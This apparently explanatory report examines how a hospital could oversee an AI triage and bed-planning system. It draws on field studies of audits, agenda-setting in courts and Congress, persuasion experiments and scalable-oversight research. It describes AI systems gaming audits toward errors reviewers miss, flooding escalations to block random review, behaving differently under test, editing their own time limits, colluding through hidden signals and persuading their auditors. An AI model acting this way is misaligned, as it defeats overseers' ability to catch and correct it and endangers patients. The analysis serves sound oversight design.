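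The hospital could create a fire alarm by having its referral system automatically send the family doctor a letter whenever the AI downgrades a patient. If each of the forty heart patients' doctors has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 99 percent. That is three times the chance that a random sample of 200 files includes one of the forty referrals. Staff spend no time on the letters until somebody replies.

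Alarms work less well when nobody has a personal reason to raise them. Olken also tested this by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where village officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. Missing wages fell, apparently because the workers who came wanted their own pay, but missing materials did not, perhaps because a little missing gravel costs each villager so little. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only where schools, rather than the village government, handed them out.

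A patient discharged 72 minutes too early probably won't complain, and neither will one who never learns that a doctor marked her referral as urgent. An AI trained only on complaints might learn to save beds at the expense of patients who seldom complain. Random audits protect those patients because a file's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether anyone complains.

### What carries over to an AI?

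The Indonesian officials and Brazilian mayors changed their behaviour because they expected a penalty. An AI that plans ahead and wants something the hospital can take away might do the same. The hospital doesn't have to rely on this, because it can have the supplier retrain the AI on what the audits find.

In retraining, the supplier scores the AI's decisions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring choices more likely. Over many rounds, the habits that reviewers catch become rarer. This effect doesn't depend on deterrence, so it can occur even if the AI has no information that audits exist.

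The deterrence condition still applies, because training responds to the average score. On average, a wrongly downgraded referral earns 1 point minus the product of the audit probability, the recognition rate and the penalty. If the result is positive, training makes such downgrades more common, even though reviewers punish every one they catch.

In some ways, an AI is easier to correct than an official. The Indonesian government couldn't make money less attractive to village heads, but the hospital can stop rewarding its AI for short lists. If the AI gains nothing from a short list, even a small penalty is enough to deter it. However, the AI may have picked up other aims in earlier training that the hospital doesn't know about and can't remove by changing the scoring rule.

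Retraining also works more slowly than a credible threat. Olken's villages responded to an announcement, whereas a model that learns only from findings cannot improve until the staff find something. At 20 bad decisions a week, the first finding takes about five weeks on average. Training software also often caps large penalties to keep learning stable. If the supplier caps them at 10 points, the hospital's 100-point penalty will have the effect of a 10-point one. The hospital can partly make up for this by searching for similar cases after each discovery, so that one bad heart referral gives the supplier forty examples to train on.

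The most serious problem is that audits can push the AI towards bad decisions that reviewers rarely recognise, as with the jobs for relatives in Indonesia. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the bad discharge decisions but only 5 percent of the bad decisions about waiting lists. The AI gains 1 point from each bad decision and loses 250 if an audit catches it. With 1 percent of decisions audited, the average penalty is 1.25 points for a bad discharge decision and 0.125 for a bad waiting-list decision. Training will therefore discourage bad discharge decisions but reinforce bad waiting-list decisions.

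If the AI ends up making 20 bad waiting-list decisions a week and no bad discharges, it makes as many bad decisions as before. But the staff will find one every 100 weeks, instead of about every 18. The hospital might conclude that the audits had worked. To guard against this, it could give a few randomly chosen files each week to specialists for a much slower review, and keep their findings out of the training data.

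These conclusions about AI follow from how training works. The field studies all concern people, so they do not show how large the effect on an AI would be.

### Too many escalations

If the hospital punishes only missed escalations, the AI's safest course is to escalate everything. This would defeat the purpose of using an AI, and it could also stop the audits. The staff have time to read only 300 files, so if the AI escalates 300 and they read those first, the audit probability for the rest falls to zero. An AI with something to hide could do this deliberately. The hospital should therefore reserve some staff time for random audits.

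The hospital can also deduct a few points, d, for each needless escalation. Suppose it no longer rewards short lists, the penalty for a missed escalation is 200 points, and the staff audit 1 percent of unescalated decisions and recognise half of the bad ones. The AI then loses 1 point on average for each bad decision it doesn't escalate. If the AI thinks a decision has a probability p of being bad, it expects to lose p points by not escalating and (1 − p) × d points by escalating. It does better to escalate when p is greater than d / (1 + d).

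| Charge for a needless escalation | AI escalates if the chance that the decision is bad exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |

The last row shows how a reasonable-looking rule can go wrong. The penalty for a missed escalation is 200, which is 20 times the charge of 10 for a needless one. But the staff read every escalated file, so the AI is charged for every needless escalation and penalized for only one missed escalation in 200. It will therefore hold back any file that it estimates has less than a 91 percent chance of being bad.

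The hospital can set the charge by comparing the time wasted reading a needless file with the time it would spend to prevent the harm from a missed decision. If these are 10 minutes and 200 minutes, the charge should be a twentieth of the expected penalty, or 0.05 points. If the AI then escalates more files than the staff can read, the hospital has to raise the charge or find more readers.

The penalty also depends on the staff's judgement. If they don't see why a case matters, they will penalise the AI for a correct warning, and retraining will teach it not to repeat such warnings. The hospital could reduce this risk by not penalising the AI when it gives a plausible reason, even if the staff decide the case was fine.

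### Can the AI tell when someone is checking?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers reported that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think they are being tested. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. In some experiments, models misbehaved more after researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test. A good result on a staged test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

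An odd address or an unusually tidy history might reveal to the AI that a fictional heart patient is a test. Reviewing real decisions afterwards is less exposed to this problem, because the AI doesn't know which files the staff will draw and so can't behave well only on those.

The AI may still be able to predict which bad decisions reviewers would fail to recognise, and late review does not prevent this. Late review also suits only low-stakes decisions, because it happens after any harm.

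How the supplier retrains the AI also matters. If the supplier reconstructs an audited case and trains on the AI's new answer, the AI may recognise the reconstruction as a test. It could then learn to escalate heart referrals in reconstructions while still downgrading them on the ward. The supplier can reduce this risk by instead scoring the AI's original decision, which it made without knowing whether anyone would read the file.

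## What changes when overseers write the questions themselves?

Random audits find bad decisions only after the AI has made them, and until then the AI still chooses what to raise. Overseers can take back some of that choice by setting part of the agenda themselves. They might require the AI to answer standing questions on a schedule, whether or not it sees a reason to. They might also reserve the right to call up any matter for review, write down their own options before seeing the AI's, or have people set the terms on which the AI works.

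| Practice | In the hospital | Power it takes back |
|---|---|---|
| Standing questions | Every Monday the AI reports which urgent referrals it downgraded | Gatekeeping, on the subjects the questions cover |
| Right to call up any matter | A cardiologist can take any referral from the AI and decide it herself | Gatekeeping, on matters somebody has heard of |
| Options written first | The duty manager lists ways to free eleven beds before she opens the AI's plan | Proposal power |
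| Terms of reference set by people | A clinical board writes the question, the limits and the order of business | Wording and order, and some proposal power |

### Questions the AI has to answer

An American military commander gives staff a list of what the commander needs to know, called the commander's critical information requirements. Some items concern the enemy and the surroundings, and others the commander's own forces. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) collects advice on the practice from a training division that observes headquarters at work. It isn't official policy, and it reports impressions rather than measurements.

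Military advice is to write the questions during planning, before events are under way. Staff officers draft them and the commander approves them. This is a weak point because the intelligence staff propose the questions about the enemy and also do much of the answering. A commander who signs the draft unread gives up most of the control over the questions that the practice was meant to secure. A hospital that asked its AI to suggest the standing questions would have the same problem.

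Headquarters also keep lists of incidents that subordinates must report at once. One sample list includes serious injury to a detainee, the accidental firing of a weapon, more than two hours' loss of communications, and "any incident that may create negative media". The first three require little judgement from the person reporting, but the last depends almost entirely on it. For the hospital's AI, "any death within 48 hours of a discharge" would likewise be a better rule than "any worrying discharge", because it leaves the AI less to decide.

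Lists like these tend to grow. The military-history site Armchair General complains that most commanders' lists are huge, and quotes General Frederick Franks, who tried to limit himself to six questions about the enemy. Even with good doctrine, the answers can be poor. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff facilitation of commander decision making in LSCO*, staff in recent exercises often failed to supply the information their commanders needed.

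The hospital might start with five questions. Each has an answer that is true and nearly worthless:

| Standing question | True but useless answer |
|---|---|
| Which urgent referrals did you downgrade this week, and why? | 400 referrals, all under the current triage criteria |
| Which free beds are there within half an hour's drive? | None that the AI can book, because the sister hospital takes bookings by phone |
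| Which options did you reject for each full ward? | A list of 6,000 combinations, with the sister hospital on line 4,112 |
| Which decisions were you least sure about? | Ten close calls between two identical beds |
| Which patients came to harm after your decisions? | None on record, because patients at the edge of the network went to other hospitals |

An AI could give all five answers without meaning to mislead anyone, since each is based on a fair literal reading of the question. Overseers can prevent some of these answers by wording the questions better. If they ask in the first question for downgrades by specialty, alongside last month's figures, forty heart referrals will probably stand out. In the second, they can ask for every empty bed, whoever books it. In the third, they can ask for the five best rejected options and the reason for rejecting each, and they can limit the fourth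 to decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm.

Rewording can't fix the fifth, because the AI doesn't have the other hospitals' records, but the staff can make the gap visible. Joint Staff J7 shows a sample display that marks each item as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed. If the hospital's AI had to mark patients it cannot follow as "not assessed", the staff would know that "none on record" didn't cover them.

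The staff could also ask follow-up questions. Judges' questions did little to improve accuracy in the debate experiments, and the staff's questions would also help little unless someone already suspected a problem.

### Calling a matter up

The US Supreme Court hears a share of its petitions about as small as the share of material the hospital's staff read. Collins's *How the justices decide … which cases to decide* counts 3,856 petitions in the 2024 term, of which the Court granted and heard argument in 73, or 1.9 percent. Law clerks do the first reading. Seven of the nine justices share a pool of clerks, which SCOTUSblog dates to 1972, when Justice Lewis Powell suggested it. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all seven chambers recommending whether to hear the case.

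Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch stay outside the pool, and their own clerks review every petition. If the pool divides its work evenly, each of its chambers writes about 550 memos a year, while each outside chamber has to review all 3,856 petitions. Collins describes this separate review as a potential check in case the pool misses something.

Any U.S. Supreme Court justice can put a petition on the list for discussion, and by custom four votes are enough to take the case. Petitions that no justice lists go on a "dead list", which the Court never publishes or explains, and are denied without discussion or a vote. So a clerk's recommendation isn't binding, but it can still decide the outcome if no justice looks further.

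Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014), in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting Process*, studied petitions from the 1986 to 1993 terms and found that a justice's agreement with a clerk from another chamber depended partly on how close the two were ideologically. This suggests that justices discount a screener they distrust. But these petitions had all reached the discussion list, so the selective labels problem recurs, and the study can't show which petitions the memos kept off the list. A better test of whether the pool changes which cases the Court hears would be to count the petitions that chambers outside the pool listed after the pool had advised against them.

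Presentation may matter too. Collins cites Adam Feldman's analysis of more than 12,300 paid petitions, which found that the Court was more likely to take a case when both sides had experienced Supreme Court lawyers, or when outsiders had filed three or more supporting briefs. Important cases probably attract good lawyers, so this doesn't prove that advocacy sways the justices. Every petition at least has a litigant who lost and wants another hearing, whereas the forty heart patients have nobody to ask for one unless the hospital tells their doctors about the downgrade.

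The US House of Representatives sets a much higher bar. Its members can force a vote on a bill that the leadership has kept off the floor, but they need 218 signatures, a majority of the full House, on a discharge petition. A 2002 Congressional Research Service report by Rick Beth, whose figures the Dreier Roundtable reprints, found that the House had adopted 26 of the 563 petitions filed since 1931, or 4.6 percent. That somewhat understates their effect, because the House took up another 42 by other means. Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* (2025) reports that, as of early 2023, the two most recent successes were in 2015 and 2002.

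Discharge petitions then came back into use. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight that had reached 218 signatures in the current Congress by 22 May 2026. Together with two from 2024, they made up more than a fifth of all successful petitions since 1935, but only one of the eight had produced a law. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* says that six of the measures had passed the House, and Axios describes several as languishing in the Senate.

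The leadership can also resist petitions. Speaker Mike Johnson briefly floated rule changes that would have made them harder to win, and he can affect the calendar. In September 2026 a petition on veterans' benefits reached 218 signatures, which started deadlines counted in legislative days, but the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. According to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026), the vote would probably wait until November.

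The hospital has good reason to copy the Court's low threshold. If a cardiologist needed half of her colleagues to agree before she could open a referral, she would seldom do it. One person's request should be enough, with a deadline in hours, and the AI should have no influence over the queue or what a request must contain. The drawback is that each matter called up uses some of the 200 extra readings.

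### Who supplies the answer?

The petition that did lead to a law concerned the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. It stayed one signature short for weeks while the Speaker kept the House out of Washington. Adelita Grijalva, a newly elected Democrat from Arizona, supplied the last signature on 12 November 2025, after a delay of nearly two months, according to Roll Call's *Epstein discharge petition picks up decisive signature in the House* (2025). The House then passed the bill 427 to 1, and President Trump signed it, though he had opposed it.

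The members had won about as much control of this agenda as anyone can, but the Justice Department still held the files and decided what to release. The Free Press Journal's *Epstein Files Row* reports that the department missed the deadline of 19 December and announced in January that it had published nearly 3.5 million pages. CBS News' *House to vote on compelling Justice Department to release more Epstein files* reports that the department released about half of the 6 million pages it holds, with many of the released pages redacted.

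Survivors and lawmakers complained that the redactions exposed victims while covering the names of possible co-conspirators. WKNO's *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote* (2026) reports that the department admitted redaction errors. The department still insists that it complied with the law, and says that many of the unreleased documents are duplicates. Outsiders can't check whether that is true without seeing the documents.

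Congress passed a second bill in December 2026 after another discharge petition. Senator Jeff Merkley criticized the first law because "it depended on the good will of the administration", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US Congress passes Epstein Files Transparency Act II by unanimous consent*. The new bill would let victims, members of Congress and state prosecutors sue, so that judges could settle disputes about withheld documents. When the Senate passed it on 2 December, Trump hadn't said whether he would sign it.

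The hospital's staff face the same difficulty with every standing question, because the AI that chose what to do also describes what it did. They can check a random sample of its answers against the records, and they can get some facts, such as the number of free beds, without going through the AI. If the AI and a doctor disagree about whether an answer is complete, someone else needs access to the underlying files to settle it.

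### Options written before the AI's

A manager who reads the AI's plan first may find it hard to think of alternatives. Boudreaux told RAND that he worries he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, and that he sees it as a warning sign when a recommendation is very easy to accept. This is one researcher's habit, but experiments have tested the same idea.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people who had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these obstacles made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, although they still did so too often. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this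 error, so a hospital that let managers vote on whether to keep such a design would probably drop it.

A later trial with doctors gave less support to committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases. Average scores were 85 percent for those who saw the AI's opinion first, 82 percent for those who gave their own first, and 75 percent for those with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant. Committing first may do little for accuracy when the AI is usually right.

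But neither experiment counted the options that the AI had left out, and finding those is the main reason for overseers to write the questions themselves. Research on creative work is more directly relevant. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as better on average, but those stories were also more alike. In another 2024 experiment, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch designs for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an image generator produced fewer and less varied ideas than those who worked without help, and stuck more closely to an example they had been shown.

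Stories and avatars are very different from bed plans, but if managers react in a similar way, asking several of them won't help much once they have all read the same plan. Suppose each of three managers, working alone, has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the sister hospital. The chance that at least one of them thinks of it is then 66 percent. If reading the AI's plan first cuts each manager's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance falls to 27 percent.

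Spending five minutes writing a question for each of the 100 escalated matters would take more than eight hours a week, so the staff would have to write their own questions only for the important ones. The AI should then be required to develop the manager's options as fully as its own. Otherwise she will be comparing her one-line note about phoning the sister hospital with a finished plan that has transport already booked.

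### Terms of reference

In Britain, a minister who sets up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 writes its terms of reference after consulting the person who will chair it, so the people under investigation don't define the question. This safeguard depends on the minister being independent of those people, but the minister may be responsible for the department under investigation.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts "steering". They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that giving an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to pursue that goal, so a person who can only pause the agent or approve its results intervenes late. Steering is demanding because the user has to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.

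The hospital's clinical board might define Thursday's problem as finding eleven beds by noon, anywhere in the network, without postponing anyone's operation a second time. Those terms allow the use of beds at the sister hospital. People can also get the terms wrong, for instance by limiting the search to one building, so the AI should be free to suggest changes in writing for the board to accept or refuse.

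The board can also set the order in which it reviews proposals. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an AI that sets the order could leave its least defensible proposal until the end. The board could prevent this by sorting proposals by how much harm a mistake could do, as long as someone other than the AI estimates the harm. It could also shuffle them, which is cruder but can't be manipulated.

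Overseers also need to keep their written limits where the AI can't change them. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Matters nobody has heard of

All four practices depend on what people already know. The manager can ask about empty beds because she knows hospitals have them. But suppose the AI has begun to assign patients to surgeons according to how likely each patient is to complain. No one would write a standing question about that, call up a case because of it, or exclude it in the terms of reference, because it wouldn't occur to anyone that a bed-planning system might do this.

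The best reply is that overseers need less foresight to ask about outcomes than to ask about methods. Asking "Which groups of patients did worse this quarter than similar patients last year?" might reveal the effects of the assignment rule even if nobody had imagined the rule. Military experience supports this. Joint Staff J7 found that senior commanders who tied their questions to specific, pre-arranged decisions often made them too narrow. Many commanders now include among their questions their most important measures of whether the operation is achieving its aims.

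Outcome questions are slow to reveal problems, however. Suppose the network normally admits 25 heart patients a month as emergencies, and one in twenty of the patients whose referrals the AI wrongly downgrades becomes an emergency too. A single batch of forty adds two admissions, too few to distinguish from chance, since a monthly count of that size commonly varies by about five either way. If the AI downgrades forty every week for a quarter, it adds 26 admissions to an expected 75. That is about three times the usual variation in a quarterly count and should be easy to notice, but by then 26 people have had an emergency that an earlier appointment might have prevented.

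The staff would also have to look at heart patients separately. Among 3,000 emergency admissions, 26 more would be hard to notice because the total ordinarily varies by about 55. So somebody has to decide in advance how to group the patients, and it shouldn't be the AI, which could choose groups in which the harm averages out. Breaking the figures down by specialty, age, district and referring practice takes some foresight, but far less than guessing how the AI might go wrong. With enough groups, a few will look alarming by chance every quarter, and the staff will waste time investigating them.

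The figures should come from admission systems and death registers, including those of neighbouring hospitals, rather than from the AI. They would show that heart patients were doing badly, but not why. A cardiologist could then call up every heart referral from that quarter and find the downgrades.

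## Which remedies still work when the AI is far more capable than its overseer?

Most of the remedies depend at some point on a person recognising a better option or a bad decision, and this gets harder as the capability gap grows. A cardiologist who calls up the forty downgraded referrals can see that some of those patients shouldn't wait, but she couldn't if the AI had ranked them by patterns in heart scans that no cardiologist can read.

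### Three separate gaps

An AI can be better than its overseer at finding options, understanding a case and arguing, and its lead may be much larger in one of these than in the others.

The AI's advantage in finding options may be the easiest gap to tolerate, because people can often recognise a good option they would never have found. The AI might consider 6,000 ways to free eleven beds while the duty manager thinks of five, but once somebody mentions the fourteen beds at the sister hospital, she can confirm them by phone.

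A gap in understanding is more serious, because the overseer may have the right option in front of her and not know it. The gap can also be hard for her to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

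*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent. If reviewers can do the analysis themselves, the AI adds nothing, and if they can't, checking it properly means redoing the work. The argument goes too far, since checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it, and reviewers who read a random sample redo only a small part of the work. But it does apply when the only way to check the AI's answer is to work it out again.

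The third gap is in persuasion. A manager may understand a case well enough to decide it correctly and still let a skilful argument change her mind.

| Remedy | What the overseer must still be able to do | Gap that weakens it most |
|---|---|---|
| Better fall-back | Keep a sound default working, and refuse when in doubt | Persuasion |
| Right to amend | Tell which changes would improve the plan | Understanding |
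| Rival proposers | Tell which proposal is better | Understanding |
| Debate | Judge the last disputed point on its merits | Persuasion |
| Random audits | Recognise a bad decision when she reads it | Understanding |
| Standing questions | Know what to ask, and check the answers | Finding options |
| Calling up a matter | Hear about it, then decide it herself | Understanding |
| Options written first | Think of options worth adding | Finding options |

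Random audits still partly work when the AI is far more capable than its overseer. Anyone with a random number generator can draw the week's 200 files, and the AI's skill has no effect on which files come up. Judging the files does take expertise, however. If reviewers recognise only 5 percent of the bad decisions they review, their weekly chance of finding any of 20 bad decisions falls from 18 percent to about 1 percent.

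Improving the fall-back is the remedy that depends least on the manager's understanding. If the manual bed plan is sound, she can safely refuse a proposal she doesn't understand. But if she understands none of the AI's proposals, she has reason to doubt them all, and if she refuses them all, the AI is of no use to the hospital.

She could rely on the AI's track record instead. Suppose a good plan saves the ward 4 hours of delay compared with the manual plan, and a bad one adds 76. Accepting the AI's plans then reduces delay on average if more than 95 percent of them are good. She can apply this rule without understanding any of the plans, but someone still has to establish the percentage. The rule also fails if the AI makes good plans until it has a chance to gain a great deal from a bad one.

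The earlier discharge example showed that the manager loses more by keeping the decision as the AI's lead in knowledge grows. A hospital could therefore give up its right to amend for sensible reasons, one decision at a time, without ever learning whether the AI's bias was small.

### Advisers who can hide facts but not forge them

An overseer might partly make up for being less capable than the AI by drawing inferences from what it doesn't tell her. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but a careful customer will wonder what the salesman left out.

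*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses when this kind of suspicion is enough and when a decision-maker also needs competing advisers. The advisers in the paper provide verifiable information, so they can withhold a fact but can't invent one, unlike the advisers in the earlier discharge examples, who could claim anything.

Suppose twelve patients need beds, and a third hospital has 0, 4, 8 or 12 free, each equally likely. The manager will transfer as many patients as she thinks it has beds for and send the rest home early. The AI's goal is to maximize early discharges. It can show her the third hospital's bed record or withhold it, but can't alter it.

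If the manager treats a missing record as uninformative, she will plan on the average of 6 beds. The AI will then show the record when there are 0 or 4 beds and leave it out when there are 8 or 12. A sophisticated manager expects this, so she takes a missing record to mean 8 or 12 beds and plans on 10. But then the AI does better by showing the record when there are 8 beds, so a missing record can only mean 12. She therefore learns the true number every time, even though her only adviser is biased.

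A manager who has never thought of the third hospital sends all twelve patients home, and the AI has no reason to correct her. A rival that also wants early discharges changes nothing, because it will leave out the record too. But a rival that wants as few early discharges as possible will show her the record whenever there is a free bed, so she doesn't need to be suspicious or to know about the third hospital beforehand.

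Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusions in general form. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the advisers' preferences. If she isn't sophisticated or well informed, competition generally isn't enough, though it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings, she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

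This result is encouraging for overseers of a very capable AI, because an opposed rival can make up for the overseer's inability to find some options. But the result assumes idealised players, and each of its assumptions is doubtful for AI advisers.

**Checkable claims.** The manager can look up a bed count but not a patient's readmission risk, and the more capable the AI is, the more of its reasons are likely to be ones she can't check. She also has to know that the AI has the record. Suppose it looks at the third hospital's beds only half the time, and she can't tell when it has. A record may then be missing because the AI never looked, so it can safely hide 8 or 12 beds, and the best she can do is plan on about 7. A standing question helps because an AI that has to report the bed count every day has no innocent reason to leave it out.

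Suspicion works only if the manager knows which way the AI leans. If she thinks it wants early discharges when it really wants transfers, she will assume that a missing record would have shown twelve free beds. The AI can then leave the record out every time, and she may send twelve patients to a full hospital. The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement modelled a decision-maker who consults several experts without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage her from asking anyone else. The decision-maker can end up worse off when there are more experts, when a larger share of them are trustworthy, or when consulting them gets cheaper. His experts make claims that she can't check, just as the manager can't check two estimates of readmission risk.

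The hospital can give the two AIs opposed interests by rewarding one for empty beds and the other for low readmissions. But as with collusion, AIs with opposed interests in discharge times may still share an interest in hiding something else.

### Oversight across a measured gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer grows. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Equally rated players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about one game in eleven.

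They measured each AI model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as an overseer and as the AI being overseen.

| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
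| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best by far, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The other figures are also uncertain, because the models' general ratings differed by at most 274 points and Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines well beyond what they had tested. The percentages already assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. All the overseers were AI models, so the results provide little direct evidence about how well a duty manager would do.

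The pattern within each game may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general capability than reviewers did, because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave badly, and real sabotage can be subtler than a flaw in a single short program.

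Two newer experiments varied the judge's ability. When Elasky and colleagues used a stronger model as the judge in one set of programming debates, debate's advantage over hearing one side shrank from 14 points to about 3 on a 100-point scale, because the stronger judge needed less help. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their training experiment and found that a further round of rebuttal now helped. With that round, the AI they trained was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. Rebuttals added little in the debates described earlier, so a manager far less capable than the AIs may need a longer exchange than one close to their level.

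An overseer may also be able to help without judging a whole answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from a weaker model improved a stronger model's work, as long as the comments weren't misleading. Similarly, a manager who can't assess a bed plan might still point out that nobody has asked about weekend staffing. This depends on the stronger AI trying to use the comment well, so it offers little protection against an AI with other aims.

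Oversight protocols of this kind have had little use outside the laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, and knew of no literature on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output.

### When the AI argues better than any expert

Engels and colleagues used machines as judges. The best evidence on how people respond to very persuasive AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

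| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

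The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This matters for every remedy in which a person makes the final choice between arguments. Debate relies on the honest side having some advantage, and in this case it had very little, although no opponent was there to point out the errors.

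This evidence has several limits when applied to the hospital. The participants were giving opinions on policy, where a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake, and had no professional responsibility for the answer. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue. In a debate, two equally persuasive AIs may largely cancel out each other's influence, and in the earlier experiments judges usually did better with a debate than with one adviser. The manager is most exposed to persuasion when a single AI explains its own plan to her and her only power is to refuse it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar danger, that an AI with its own aims could persuade its auditors.

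The hospital can reduce the AI's advantage by limiting how much the AI may write, which also makes checking more effective. If the AI makes 37 claims, three of them false, and the manager checks three at random against the records, she has a 23 percent chance of catching at least one false claim. If the AI may make only 12 claims and three are still false, her chance is 62 percent. Hiding her personal details from the AI would probably help less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports large experiments in which the factual detail in an AI's messages mattered more than tailoring them to the reader, though other studies found stronger effects from tailoring.

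Persuasion also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The duty manager can't wait that long to fill a ward, but the clinical board could reconsider a standing rule months after the AI argued for it, without letting the AI argue again.

### Can a trusted AI read the files?

If people can't judge the AI's decisions, another AI could do it for them. The second AI could read all 19,900 unescalated decisions, or explain each of the 200 sampled files to the reviewer. It could also monitor conversations. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a "warden", a model that follows a user's exchange with a possibly manipulative AI and either sends the user a private warning or stays silent.

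Suppose the assistant recognises 60 percent of the 20 bad decisions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. It will flag 12 bad decisions and about 199 good ones, and the total of about 211 is slightly more than the staff can read. Staff who can't tell the good decisions from the bad will have to rely on the assistant's explanations, so they are again choosing between an AI's arguments. They could instead treat every flag as a refusal, so that a flagged referral stays urgent whatever the explanation. Staff don't need to understand the decisions to do this, but it applies the safe default to about 199 good decisions a week, and the 8 bad decisions the assistant missed still go through.

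The hospital also needs a reason to trust the assistant. An older, weaker model may have a longer record of good behaviour, but it would also be less capable than the AI it helps oversee. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other AI agents and could interrupt them. One supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented damage overall and raised false alarms in only 2 of 25 successful runs. But all the failures came from the three weakest of the four agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising an agent much stronger than its supervisor.

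A model as capable as the hospital's AI might share its blind spots or collude with it, just as a rival proposer might. Reading the messages between the two may not reveal collusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Motwani and colleagues showing that AI agents can collude through signals hidden from an overseer.

Oversight is harder to keep independent if AI also builds the tools for it. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a structured argument that its models can't secretly pursue aims of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that if AI systems help to write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI, an AI could attack those safeguards. The hospital would have this problem if its AI maintained the software that draws the random sample.

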